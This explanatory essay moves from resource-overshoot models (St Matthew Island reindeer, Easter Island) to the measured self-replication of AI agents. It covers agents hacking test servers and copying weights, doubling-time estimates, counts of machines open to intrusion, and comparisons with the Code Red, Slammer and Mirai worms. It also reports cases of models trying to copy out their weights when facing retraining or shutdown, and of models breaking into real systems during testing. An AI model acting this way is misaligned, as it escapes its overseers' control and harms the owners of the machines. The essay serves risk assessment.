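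In this version the resource recovers once the population has fallen far enough. Permanent damage requires a threshold below which the resource shrinks even if nobody uses it. One way to write this is to multiply the regrowth term by (x − q), where q is the threshold. In *Environmental crises*, Taylor later added a tipping point to the 1998 model and found that the population and resource settle at a steady level from some starting points and both disappear from others. If two populations start out almost alike, one can therefore survive while the other dies out.

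### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for a small radio station that it soon abandoned. The animals had no predators and a thick mat of lichen to eat. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) put the herd at about 1,350 in 1957. It had grown by an average of 34 percent a year, doubling every 2.4 years. The biologist David Klein counted 6,000 reindeer in 1963 and only 42 in 1966, according to his 1968 paper, which Lee (2023) reprints in full in *Note to File*.

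The herd had grown past what the island could support for long. Klein cites a recommended maximum of 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile, which would be about 2,300 for the whole island. Judging by its growth rate after 1957, the herd passed that number about four years before the crash. Lichen was 8 to 12 centimetres deep on an ungrazed island nearby, but rarely deeper than 1 centimetre on St Matthew's old winter pastures. Adult females weighed 38 percent less in 1963 than in 1957. In 2005 St Matthew still had only 12 percent as much lichen as similar places on the ungrazed island.

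The cause of the crash is less clear. The die-off probably happened entirely in the winter of 1963–64, one of the snowiest on record in the region. The skeletons had no fat in the marrow, which showed that the animals had starved. Klein blamed a combination of overgrazed lichen, too many animals, their poor condition and the deep snow.

Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argue that the weather would have killed the herd regardless of its size. Klein had reported a fall from 75 calves per hundred cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but they trace the higher figure to the wrong sample and calculate about 60 in both years. The herd was also still growing by about 28 percent a year. They also show that a crash doesn't require crowding. Bathurst Island in Arctic Canada had less than one caribou for every five square kilometres, compared with 18 reindeer per square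 kilometre on St Matthew, yet the caribou lost 30, 78 and 83 percent of their number in three successive years of severe snow and ice.

Klein's best counterargument is that reindeer on St Paul Island, some 250 miles away, survived the same winter well. But the comparison isn't decisive, because nobody knows whether ice had sealed the ground on St Matthew. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports that Klein and two climatologists later reconstructed the winter and found that deep, crusted snow had kept the St Matthew herd from food that was already depleted.

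In all four small models, growth slows to zero before the population starts to fall. None can go from 28 percent growth to a 99 percent loss in a single winter, which supports Miller and colleagues on one point, that overgrazing alone is a poor explanation for the speed of the crash. Overgrazing may still have made the crash worse, but data from one herd in one winter aren't enough to tell by how much. Miller and colleagues themselves expected lichen loss to limit the herd eventually, through a decline lasting years.

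An earlier herd on St Paul comes closer to that pattern. It grew for 27 years, peaked in 1938 and then declined for 12 years, losing less than 7 percent in the first year and 36 percent in the second. But Miller and colleagues attribute the last three years of heavy losses to weather. Reindeer on South Georgia, where winters are milder, appeared to have levelled off at about 4,000.

The St Matthew herd never recovered. Only one male was known to have survived, and he was probably infertile, so the herd was below its critical population size, the number it needed to grow again.

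### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is the best-known supposed example of a society that destroyed its own resources. In the usual story, Polynesian settlers cut down the island's palm forest, their population grew well beyond what the land could feed, and war and famine followed before Europeans arrived in 1722.

Brander and Taylor fitted the regrowth model to Easter Island. They started with 40 people in about the year 400 and set the growth rate of the combined forest and soil at 4 percent per decade, because the island's palm took 40 to 60 years to bear fruit. The simulated population reaches about 10,000 after 900 years and falls to about 3,800 by 1722, close to the roughly 3,000 that Europeans found. Their settings imply a long-run population of about 4,800, so the peak is roughly twice what the island could sustain.

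They then changed only the resource's growth rate, to 35 percent per decade, to represent the faster-growing palms on other Polynesian islands. With faster regrowth, the population peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, a fall of less than 1 percent.

The model has not held up well as history. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota et al., 2024) puts the settlement of the island at around 1250, more than eight centuries later than Brander and Taylor did. Starting the same equations with 40 people in 1250 gives a population of roughly 2,600 in 1722, still increasing. The model therefore produces about the right population for 1722 with or without a collapse, depending on the starting date. With the later date, however, it leaves more than 90 percent of the forest and soil resource intact, although the island had actually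 lost its forest. Rats that came with the settlers probably contributed to that loss, and the model doesn't include them.

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also tested directly for a collapse. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who were probably born before the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and smallpox reduced the population to about 110. A severe crash leaves traces in the genomes of later generations, so they simulated histories with a crash in the 1600s and compared the results with the real genomes. Crashes that left only 10 to 50 percent of the people alive did not fit, and the best match was steady growth with no crash.

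Evidence about food supports the same conclusion. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in gardens covered or mixed with rocks, which kept the soil moist and added nutrients. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) mapped these gardens from satellite images and found only 0.76 square kilometres of them, while earlier work had estimated between about 4 and 21. By its calculation, the gardens, fish and other crops could feed about 3,000 people. A previous study using the larger garden area had allowed for more than 16,000. Modern building and farming have disturbed about 25 square kilometres of the island and may have destroyed some gardens, so the original garden area could have been larger.

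Some researchers still argue for declines before 1722. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* uses radiocarbon dates to infer several declines lasting generations, which it links to climate and the loss of palms. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* combines radiocarbon dates with environmental records and finds no such collapse. The genetic results rule out the loss of half the population or more but not smaller declines, so a compromise is possible. A fall to a fifth of the peak, as in the popular story, now looks very unlikely. Marshall (2026), in *What really happened on Easter Island?*, also concludes that the new evidence contradicts the account that Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* made famous.

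Neither of the two famous cases is a clear example of a population that crashed only because it outgrew its resources. Such crashes are mathematically possible, but these cases are weak evidence that they are common.

### A checklist for any growing population

1. Is the resource a stock or a flow? A steady flow can support a plateau. A stock that nothing renews can't support any population forever, and doubling it buys about one doubling time. If the resource regrows, what matters is its growth rate compared with the population's. In the Easter Island model, the population initially grows at about 9 percent per decade. It overshoots badly when the resource regrows at 4 percent and hardly at all at 35 percent.

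2. How long is the response delay in doubling times? With a fixed ceiling, a delay of less than about half a doubling time is harmless, one between 0.5 and 2.3 causes overshoot and shrinking swings, and a longer one causes lasting cycles. A month's delay is therefore harmless to a population that doubles every year but not to one that doubles every week.

3. Does overuse damage the ceiling? If the damage heals, the population can recover after it falls. If the resource has a threshold below which it can't regrow, one large overshoot can be permanent. Damage short of the threshold still matters, because it leaves less in reserve for a bad winter.

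## How fast can AI agents copy themselves today?

Whether a delay causes overshoot depends on how fast the population doubles. For AI copies, that depends on how often copying attempts succeed and how long they take. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured both, but they used computers they had prepared for the tests and mostly skipped the steps that would be hardest in the outside world.

### Copying onto a machine that is already open

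Self-replication is easiest when the agent already has access to the second machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested this case in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They built 32 agents from different language models and gave each one ten tries to replicate itself, without explaining how. To succeed, an agent had to transfer its weights and scaffolding to the other machine, install any missing software, and start a copy that would keep working without the original.

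Eleven of the 32 agents could do this. The success rate tended to rise with the size of the model, for example from 10 percent with 14 billion weights to 70 percent with 123 billion. Each model had only ten tries, so the individual rates are rough. The researchers stopped each try with a model of more than 70 billion weights after two hours, so any successful copy by these models took at most two hours.

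RepliBench, a test from the same year, led to a more cautious conclusion. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built it, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published it. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up copies, and keeping them running for a long time. Five leading models succeeded at many of the tasks, but the researchers judged that none was yet a credible threat.

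The two results are compatible, because the Fudan agents needed only some of the abilities that RepliBench covers. RepliBench also tests each ability separately. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the tries are independent, a success rate of 7 percent per try is enough to give it that chance. An agent that had to complete many steps in a row at that rate would rarely finish.

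### Breaking in and then copying

An agent must gain control of somebody else's computer before it can copy itself there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the security research lab Palisade Research, tests both steps together. In each of more than 1,000 runs, an agent had to break into a test server, transfer a model and its scaffolding, and get the new copy to answer requests.

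The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The numbers in the Qwen names below give their size in billions of weights, and the percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Gained control of the server | Produced a working copy |
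|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% |

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, also reached 33 percent, while two earlier GPT-5 versions never succeeded.

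The rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months because the Claude models got better at transferring the model and getting it to run. Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 22 percent of runs, compared with 97 percent for Opus 4.6. Better hacking contributed little, since the Claude models gained control of these easy servers almost every time from the start.

Qwen3.5-122B finished the whole task in only 19 percent of runs because moderate failure rates added up over its many steps. It completed each step in at least half of the runs that reached it, and some steps in nearly all of them.

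Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single set of instructions, and nobody intervened after that. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, in a run where every step succeeded. If each step succeeds a third of the time, three successes in a row should happen only about once in 27 tries.

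A similar test with Qwen3.5-122B gave success rates of 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The researchers used a different target at each stage, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation. The second- and third-generation agents still gained control of at least 94 percent of the servers. Most of their failures came later, while they were setting up the new copy.

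Palisade made the task easier in several ways. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the defensive software companies normally run. The instructions named the target. Every server also had enough disk space and the right chips for the model, which few computers on the internet have.

### Mixed networks and household devices

Two other studies from 2026 examined whether AI could spread through more ordinary equipment. Both involved worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human help.

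Researchers at the University of Toronto's CleverHans lab built a worm directed by a language model that runs on a single graphics chip. It spread through an isolated network of servers, workstations and small connected devices. Infected machines too weak to run the model sent their queries to infected machines that could.

The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* (2026) reports 15 week-long runs of a worm on a network of 33 machines, each with at least one known weakness. On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network, and the longest line of descent was seven generations.

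If each run began with one infected machine, reaching half the network took about four doublings, or one every 30 hours. At that pace, the worm would have infected the other half in little more than a day, but it added only about four machines in the last two days. This slowdown resembles the plateau in the logistic model, although the remaining machines may have been harder to enter. The number of infected machines overstates the number of copies, since the weaker machines depended on a model running elsewhere.

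Anthropic went further and tried devices that cost less than a restaurant meal for two. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported three main results on 12 October:

- A model with 9 billion weights got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
- A model with 26 billion weights ran across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one.
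- GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, spread through a simulated network of eight Android devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle.

The results don't yet show a population of AI agents running on TV boxes alone. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the simulated devices required no login, and they were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the spread from a separate server. Turning off that server would have stopped the copying. The models that could complete the cycle were too big for the devices. The models that fitted could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

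Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. They roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Small models also did better when each generation left notes for the next. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* reports that their success rate at setting up a model then rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones (Nolan, 2026).

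Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers told the agents to spread, and that the devices were left open. The last objection is a good reason to treat four out of five as an upper limit, as Zhou and Freeman do. The instruction to spread matters less, because the experiment tested the agents' ability to spread. Kurtzer is right that nobody has yet shown a small model completing the cycle on real household devices.

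### From success rates to doubling times

Suppose every copy keeps trying to make more, each attempt takes a time T and succeeds with probability p, and no copies disappear. The population then multiplies by 1 + p in each round of attempts:

- Doubling time = 0.69 × T ÷ ln(1 + p)

When p is small, the doubling time is close to 0.69 × T ÷ p, so it doubles if the success rate halves. The table applies the formula to the experiments. For Palisade, it uses the 54 minutes from the run across three continents, although this was measured with only one of the models. The Toronto figure comes directly from the spread of the worm.

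| Experiment | Success per attempt | Time per attempt | Doubling time with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 123-billion-weight model, access given | 70% | At most 2 hours | At most 2.6 hours |
| Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6, if it could copy itself | 81% | 54 minutes | 1.0 hours |
| Palisade, Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 54 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Palisade, Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 54 minutes | 3.6 hours |
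| Palisade, Qwen3.5-122B launching each next agent itself | 6% | 54 minutes | 10.6 hours |
| Toronto worm, up to half the network | – | – | About 30 hours |
| Anthropic, 9-billion-weight model on TV boxes | 45–84% | 28–51 hours | 1.3–4 days |

The setup times for the TV boxes come from *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Anthropic's researchers estimated them from the speed of real boxes and the amount of computing a setup requires. The estimates of 1.3 to 4 days agree with Zhou and Freeman's own description of a doubling time of days, but they don't include the extra time it would take to find a device and get into it.

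Zhou and Freeman worry more about the slow devices, despite these figures. A population on TV boxes would have no central point to switch off, whereas the models that spread fastest need hardware that is rarer and easier to monitor.

All these doubling times depend on copies continuing to replicate. In Palisade's chain, each copy made only one other copy. If every copy made a single attempt and then stopped, even an 81 percent success rate would produce only about four new copies on average before an attempt failed. Exponential growth requires earlier copies to keep running and find further targets, which Palisade did not test.

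Palisade's public simulator shows how much such assumptions matter. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus makes 13,000 copies in the simulator within 12 hours. That is 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. The result is consistent with Palisade's measurements. Palisade says a copy usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. At the midpoint of 45 minutes, 12 hours allows 16 rounds, which would give about 13,300 copies at 81 percent success.

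The simulator assumes unlimited targets and no defenders removing copies, and Palisade calls its result an upper limit. Growth this fast also requires every copy to succeed as often as Opus 4.6, but in the experiment Opus 4.6 made copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds only 19 percent of the time. If one Opus agent and all its Qwen copies kept trying for the same 12 hours, they would make about 65 copies rather than 13,000. Qwen3.6-27B, which did copy itself, would make about 95.

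A population of AI agents can grow quickly even if few of its attempts to copy itself succeed. If each agent made an attempt every 54 minutes and only one attempt in a hundred worked, the population would still double in 2.6 days, as long as it lost no copies.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a population that doubles every three days grows about tenfold. One that doubled every 2.2 hours would have time for more than 100 doublings, so it would run out of machines long before anyone noticed the first break-in.

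### The time it takes to find a machine

The largest omission from these doubling times is the time needed to find new machines. Palisade gave its agents the name of their target, and the other researchers placed their agents in small networks of prepared machines. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable and are open to attack.

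Search time adds to the time per attempt. Suppose Qwen3.6-27B needed a day to find each candidate and then 54 minutes to attack it and set up a copy, with the same 33 percent success rate. Its doubling time would rise from 2.2 hours to 2.5 days. Cutting the 54 minutes to zero would then shorten the doubling time by only 4 percent. The search would also get harder as more copies competed for the same machines.

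Moving the model can be slow too. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Servers in data centres can send that much quickly, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about 13 hours. On slow connections, smaller models have an advantage that does not show up in the tests between fast servers.

The measured success rates are too high for well-defended machines, because real defences would lower them. They may already be too low for the best models on easy machines, because Palisade tested models released up to March 2026 and did not include newer ones such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra. Air and colleagues also did not adapt their scaffolding to particular models, and doing so might have improved the results. The existing data are not enough to correct either error.

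### Ability and inclination

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the agents to spread, so the results show what the agents can do when asked, not whether they would do it on their own. Air and colleagues say that they measured only ability.

The evidence on whether AI agents are inclined to copy themselves is mixed. Pan and colleagues saw some agents do so without explicit instruction after learning, while working on another task, that people intended to shut them down. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had the means. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers first trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with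 0.5 percent in a control condition.

Researchers set up each of these situations in ways that could prompt copying. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even though models' success rate when asked to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. This suggests that, at least in those tests, models did not become more likely to try replicating unprompted as they got better at it.

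Refusal rates are another sign of inclination. In Palisade's first-stage test, Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 62 percent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 10 percent. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate falls from 19 to 7 percent and Opus 4.6's from 81 to 72 percent. But refusals depended on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

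AI agents don't need an inclination to copy themselves if people direct them to do it. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI acting on its own initiative than about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. A population would grow the same way whether the first copy started itself or a criminal started it, but the difference would affect how many populations get started.

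### Outside the laboratory

AI agents have already broken into systems outside their tests. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into two outside companies without being told to, according to Common Dreams. The incident involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during internal testing.

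Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the test environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Both companies were testing without the extra safeguards they use for public models.

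These incidents weaken the argument that agents can break into only specially prepared computers. They are much weaker evidence about replication, because gaining access is only the first stage. Air and colleagues make the same distinction about an earlier incident, in which a preview version of Mythos found and used real weaknesses to escape from its test environment but did not transfer any weights or replicate.

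As of mid-October 2026, nobody had documented a self-sustaining population of AI copies, meaning one that replaces the copies it loses. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman's conclusion: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". A few undetected copies could still exist.

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a 2025 scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*, forecast a very different autumn for 2026. In the scenario, a first wave of uncontrolled AIs appears in mid-2026, after a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Their number reaches about 100,000 by November 2026 and a million in early 2027. Many rent their computers and start with money from the people who launch them. About 70 percent work mainly to earn money, 20 percent engage in cyberwarfare, and the rest pursue other goals, some of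 them destructive.

The forecast was fairly accurate about whether models could copy themselves. By May 2026, Palisade had shown open-weight models doing so, at least onto easy targets. The growth it predicted was also slower than the doubling times in the table above would allow. Growing from one copy to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, so a population that started in July would have to double about every eight days to reach that size by November. At 2.2 hours per doubling, it would take a day and a half.

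The population itself did not appear. No self-sustaining group of any size was on record in mid-October, so reaching 100,000 copies by November would have required either extraordinary secrecy or sudden, explosive growth. The cost makes secrecy hard to believe. Air and colleagues put the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so 100,000 copies would cost $2.4 to $4.8 million a day. Each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent, and neither Palisade nor Anthropic tested whether an agent could do that.

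## Does a finite supply of machines limit the speed of spread or only its size?

A finite supply of machines mostly limits the size of the spread rather than its speed. A population that keeps doubling fills even a very large supply in relatively few doublings, so when the supply runs out depends mainly on the doubling time. The supply also limits speed when copies have to search for rare machines or pay for them.

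### How long it takes to fill a ceiling

If a population starts with one copy and doubles at a steady pace, it reaches a ceiling K after:

- Filling time = doubling time × log₂(K)

The term log₂(K) is the number of doublings between one and K.

| Ceiling (K) | Doublings | Doubling every hour | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 hours | 40 days | 13 months |
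| 1 million | 19.9 | 20 hours | 60 days | 20 months |
| 10 million | 23.3 | 23 hours | 70 days | 23 months |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 30 hours | 90 days | 30 months |

The ceiling in the bottom row is 100,000 times higher than in the top row, but the population takes only a little over twice as long to reach it. Moving from the one-hour column to the one-month column multiplies the filling time by about 720. A tenfold error in K shifts the filling date by 3.3 doubling times, which is about three hours, ten days or three months depending on the column.

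The formula leaves out the slowdown near the ceiling. In the logistic model, a population that starts with one copy has reached only half the ceiling, K, after log₂(K) doubling times, and it needs another 6.6 to reach 99 percent. With a ceiling of 10 million copies and an initial doubling time of an hour, it reaches 99 percent after about 30 hours, compared with the 23 hours the formula gives.

The slowdown also comes late. A population with room for 10 million copies grows only 1 percent more slowly at 100,000 copies than it would without a limit. At a million copies it grows 10 percent more slowly, and by then it has completed 20 of the roughly 23 doublings between one copy and 10 million.

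New chips raise the ceiling while the population grows, but this matters only if the spread is slow. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the ceiling rose at that rate, a population that doubled every month would reach it after about 27 months instead of 23. If the population doubled every hour, the delay would be only seconds.

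### How many machines could hold a copy?

The best counts are of specialised AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. The figure is approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for individual chips that mostly span a factor of two, and it doesn't subtract retired chips.

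Sales have continued since then. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If companies sold another 50 to 100 percent of the earlier total during 2026, the total is now 30 to 40 million.

Some of these chips aren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 20 million Nvidia H100s, but that only 12 to 16 million H100s' worth was running, because installation takes months. Others have too little memory. In the Palisade experiments, Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Many recent chips have at least that much, so perhaps 40 to 70 percent of all AI chips sold are both running and big enough.

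Larger models reduce how many copies can run at once. Qwen3.5-122B needed two such chips, so half as many copies would fit as for a model that needs one. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of compressed weights would fill at least 18.

The next step in the estimate is much less certain. A chip counts towards the ceiling for unauthorised copies only if an intruder can reach and enter the machine it is in. Epoch AI finds that the five largest cloud companies owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies can afford good security, but they also rent chips to customers who may set up their own servers carelessly. Nobody has published a count of the chips that are open to intrusion, so a range from one in a thousand to one in ten is a guess.

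The machine must also have spare capacity, or its owner would notice the loss immediately. Few chips probably stand idle for long, because demand for AI output is outgrowing supply, as Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). But individual firms can still leave chips unused between projects. Settling the matter would require measuring the idle share, which the table assumes is 1 to 20 percent.

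| Step | Share that remains | Chips left |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2026 | – | 30–40 million |
| Running, with enough memory for Qwen3.6-27B | 40–70% | 12–28 million |
| Reachable and open to intrusion | 0.1–10% | 12,000–2.8 million |
| Idle enough that the owner wouldn't notice | 1–20% | 120–560,000 |

The share of machines open to intrusion is the least certain estimate, and it alone accounts for a hundredfold of the uncertainty. The final range is so wide that it gives almost no information about how large a population could become, but it still gives a usable range for how soon the population would reach its limit. At the 2.2 hours per doubling that Palisade's results imply for this model, a population would fill 120 places in about 15 hours and 560,000 in about 42, if finding the machines took no time.

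These figures count the places where a model could run. The number of agents could be higher, because a chip that runs a model can usually serve several agents at once, just as it would serve several customers.

Consumer devices are far more numerous, with well over a billion personal computers in use. At half a byte per weight, a 9-billion-weight model takes up 4.5 gigabytes, so it would fit on most of them, though it might run slowly. If 500 million to a billion computers could hold such a model, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100 could be broken into at the same time, the ceiling would be between 50,000 and 10 million machines. The need for idle machines is less of a constraint here, since most home computers do nothing for much of the day. The main doubt is whether models this small can do the work. In Anthropic's tests, they could not yet complete the whole cycle.

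That may change quickly. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used scores for more than 5,000 open models to track the model size needed to reach a given average on six benchmarks. At one score level, the required size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned models to do well on such tests without making them more useful. If the trend is even partly real, it could increase the number of suitable devices, but ten times as many would add only 3.3 doublings to the time needed to fill them. A file a tenth of the size would also take a tenth of the time to send, which could shorten every doubling.

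### What computer worms did

Computer worms are the closest precedent, because they have repeatedly run out of vulnerable machines to infect. Each worm also gives a rough count of the machines open to a particular kind of intrusion at one time, the number missing from the estimates above.

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, a few weeks after Microsoft released a patch. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, measured the worm's spread by watching a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so machines that kept trying were probably infected.

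The worm came in two almost identical versions. Both picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever they found there. In the first, released on 12 July, a programming flaw made every infected machine work through the same list of addresses. Most attempts therefore reached machines that were already infected or could not be infected, and the worm spread slowly. The second, which appeared on 19 July, gave each machine a different list and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

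Few historical comparisons are this well controlled. The two versions exploited the same weakness in the same software a week apart, so they could infect nearly the same number of machines. They differed only in how efficiently they searched for those machines.

The second version grew much as the logistic model predicts. Moore and colleagues found that it spread exponentially from about 11:00 to 16:30, then slowed as vulnerable machines became harder to find. Near the peak, the number of infections fell below the model's prediction because some owners had repaired or disconnected their machines and because the worm stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed.

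The peak rate of infection gives an estimate of the doubling time. In the logistic model, a population grows fastest when it reaches half its ceiling, K, and its growth rate is then rK/4. Code Red peaked at about 2,000 new machines a minute. With K at 359,000, r is 4 × 2,000 ÷ 359,000, or about 2.2 percent a minute, for a doubling time of about 31 minutes. At that pace, a worm starting on one machine would take 9.5 hours to infect half the pool. Code Red reached its peak rate after roughly 6.5 hours, so it probably started on several machines or doubled faster at first.

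The Slammer worm spread far faster in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected at least 75,000 machines, over 90 percent of those vulnerable to it, within ten minutes. If the supply of vulnerable machines had been the only limit, the logistic model predicts that it would have reached 90 percent in under three minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because infected machines were sending so much traffic that many network connections had no capacity left. Network capacity is a flow, and the shortage of it slowed the worm without lowering the number of machines it could eventually infect.

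Mirai spread through cameras, routers and other household devices in 2016, mostly by trying common factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) puts its early doubling time at about 75 minutes. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, later stayed at 200,000 to 300,000, and peaked at about 600,000 after new variants began to attack other kinds of device. Those variants increased the number of devices the worm could infect, although the total number of devices in the world had not grown.

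| Worm | Machines infected | Early doubling time | Course of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 359,000 | About 31 minutes | Slowing after 6.5 hours, stopped by its own timer after 14 |
| Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes |
| Mirai, August 2016 onwards | Up to 600,000 | 75 minutes | 65,000 in 20 hours, peak after about four months |

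Mirai's peak number of infected machines was eight times Slammer's total, but Slammer's infections doubled more than 500 times as fast. Knowing only how many machines each worm could infect would not have shown which one spread faster.

Judging by the worms, one type of weakness exposes tens or hundreds of thousands of machines at a time. AI agents might reach more, because they don't depend on a single weakness. Air and colleagues gave their agents four kinds of weakness to find, though all were easy. On the other hand, few of the devices Mirai infected could have held a language model.

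Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so published totals can count the same infected machine many times. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million internet addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Treating the larger number as the ceiling would make it 14 times too high, but would add less than four doubling times to the estimated time to reach it.

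### How the outbreaks ended

None of these worms used up its machines. What shrank the pool was patching, which closed the weakness for good.

Restarting a computer infected with Code Red removed the worm but left the computer as vulnerable as before, and many machines caught the worm again while their owners were installing the patch. In the logistic model, a restart reduces the number of infected machines, while a patch lowers the ceiling on that number.

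Owners were slow to patch their machines. From late July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day. Despite heavy news coverage, the patched share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day until the end of the month. Code Red resumed on 1 August, as programmed, and the patched share climbed from 32 to 64 percent over the following weeks. By 14 August, the share was 66 percent in the United Kingdom and 13 percent in China.

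The researchers still saw no significant change in the overall activity of Code Red and a later, unrelated worm called CodeRedII between August and 1 October, when CodeRedII's built-in timer shut it down. Patching had made the pool of vulnerable machines smaller, but the worms' own timers caused the sudden stops, and an AI population might have no such timer.

### What does limit early speed

The number of vulnerable machines affects how fast a randomly searching worm spreads, though this isn't obvious from the logistic equation. The internet's standard address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, so with 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one address in 12,000 belonged to one. Each machine infected with Code Red tried roughly 11 addresses a second and so took about 18 minutes on average to find a target. If only a tenth as many machines had been vulnerable, each search would have taken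 about three hours.

For such a worm, the growth rate r depends on the ceiling K. If the pool is ten times smaller, each doubling takes ten times as long, so the worm takes longer to fill the small pool than the large one. The claim that a ceiling hardly affects early growth therefore holds only if copies can find machines easily.

The second Code Red outbreak fits this pattern loosely. It infected about 275,000 machines on 1 August, a quarter fewer than in July. If the growth rate was proportional to the size of the pool, the peak rate of infection should have fallen by about 40 percent. It fell by 75 percent, from about 2,000 machines a minute to about 500. Some internet providers temporarily blocked the traffic the worm relied on, which may account for part of the difference.

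Machines with AI chips are much rarer than web servers were. If 12,000 of them (the low estimate in the table above) were open to intrusion, a random search at Code Red's pace would take about nine hours to find one. A language model could presumably search more selectively, though the laboratory tests did not include this step.

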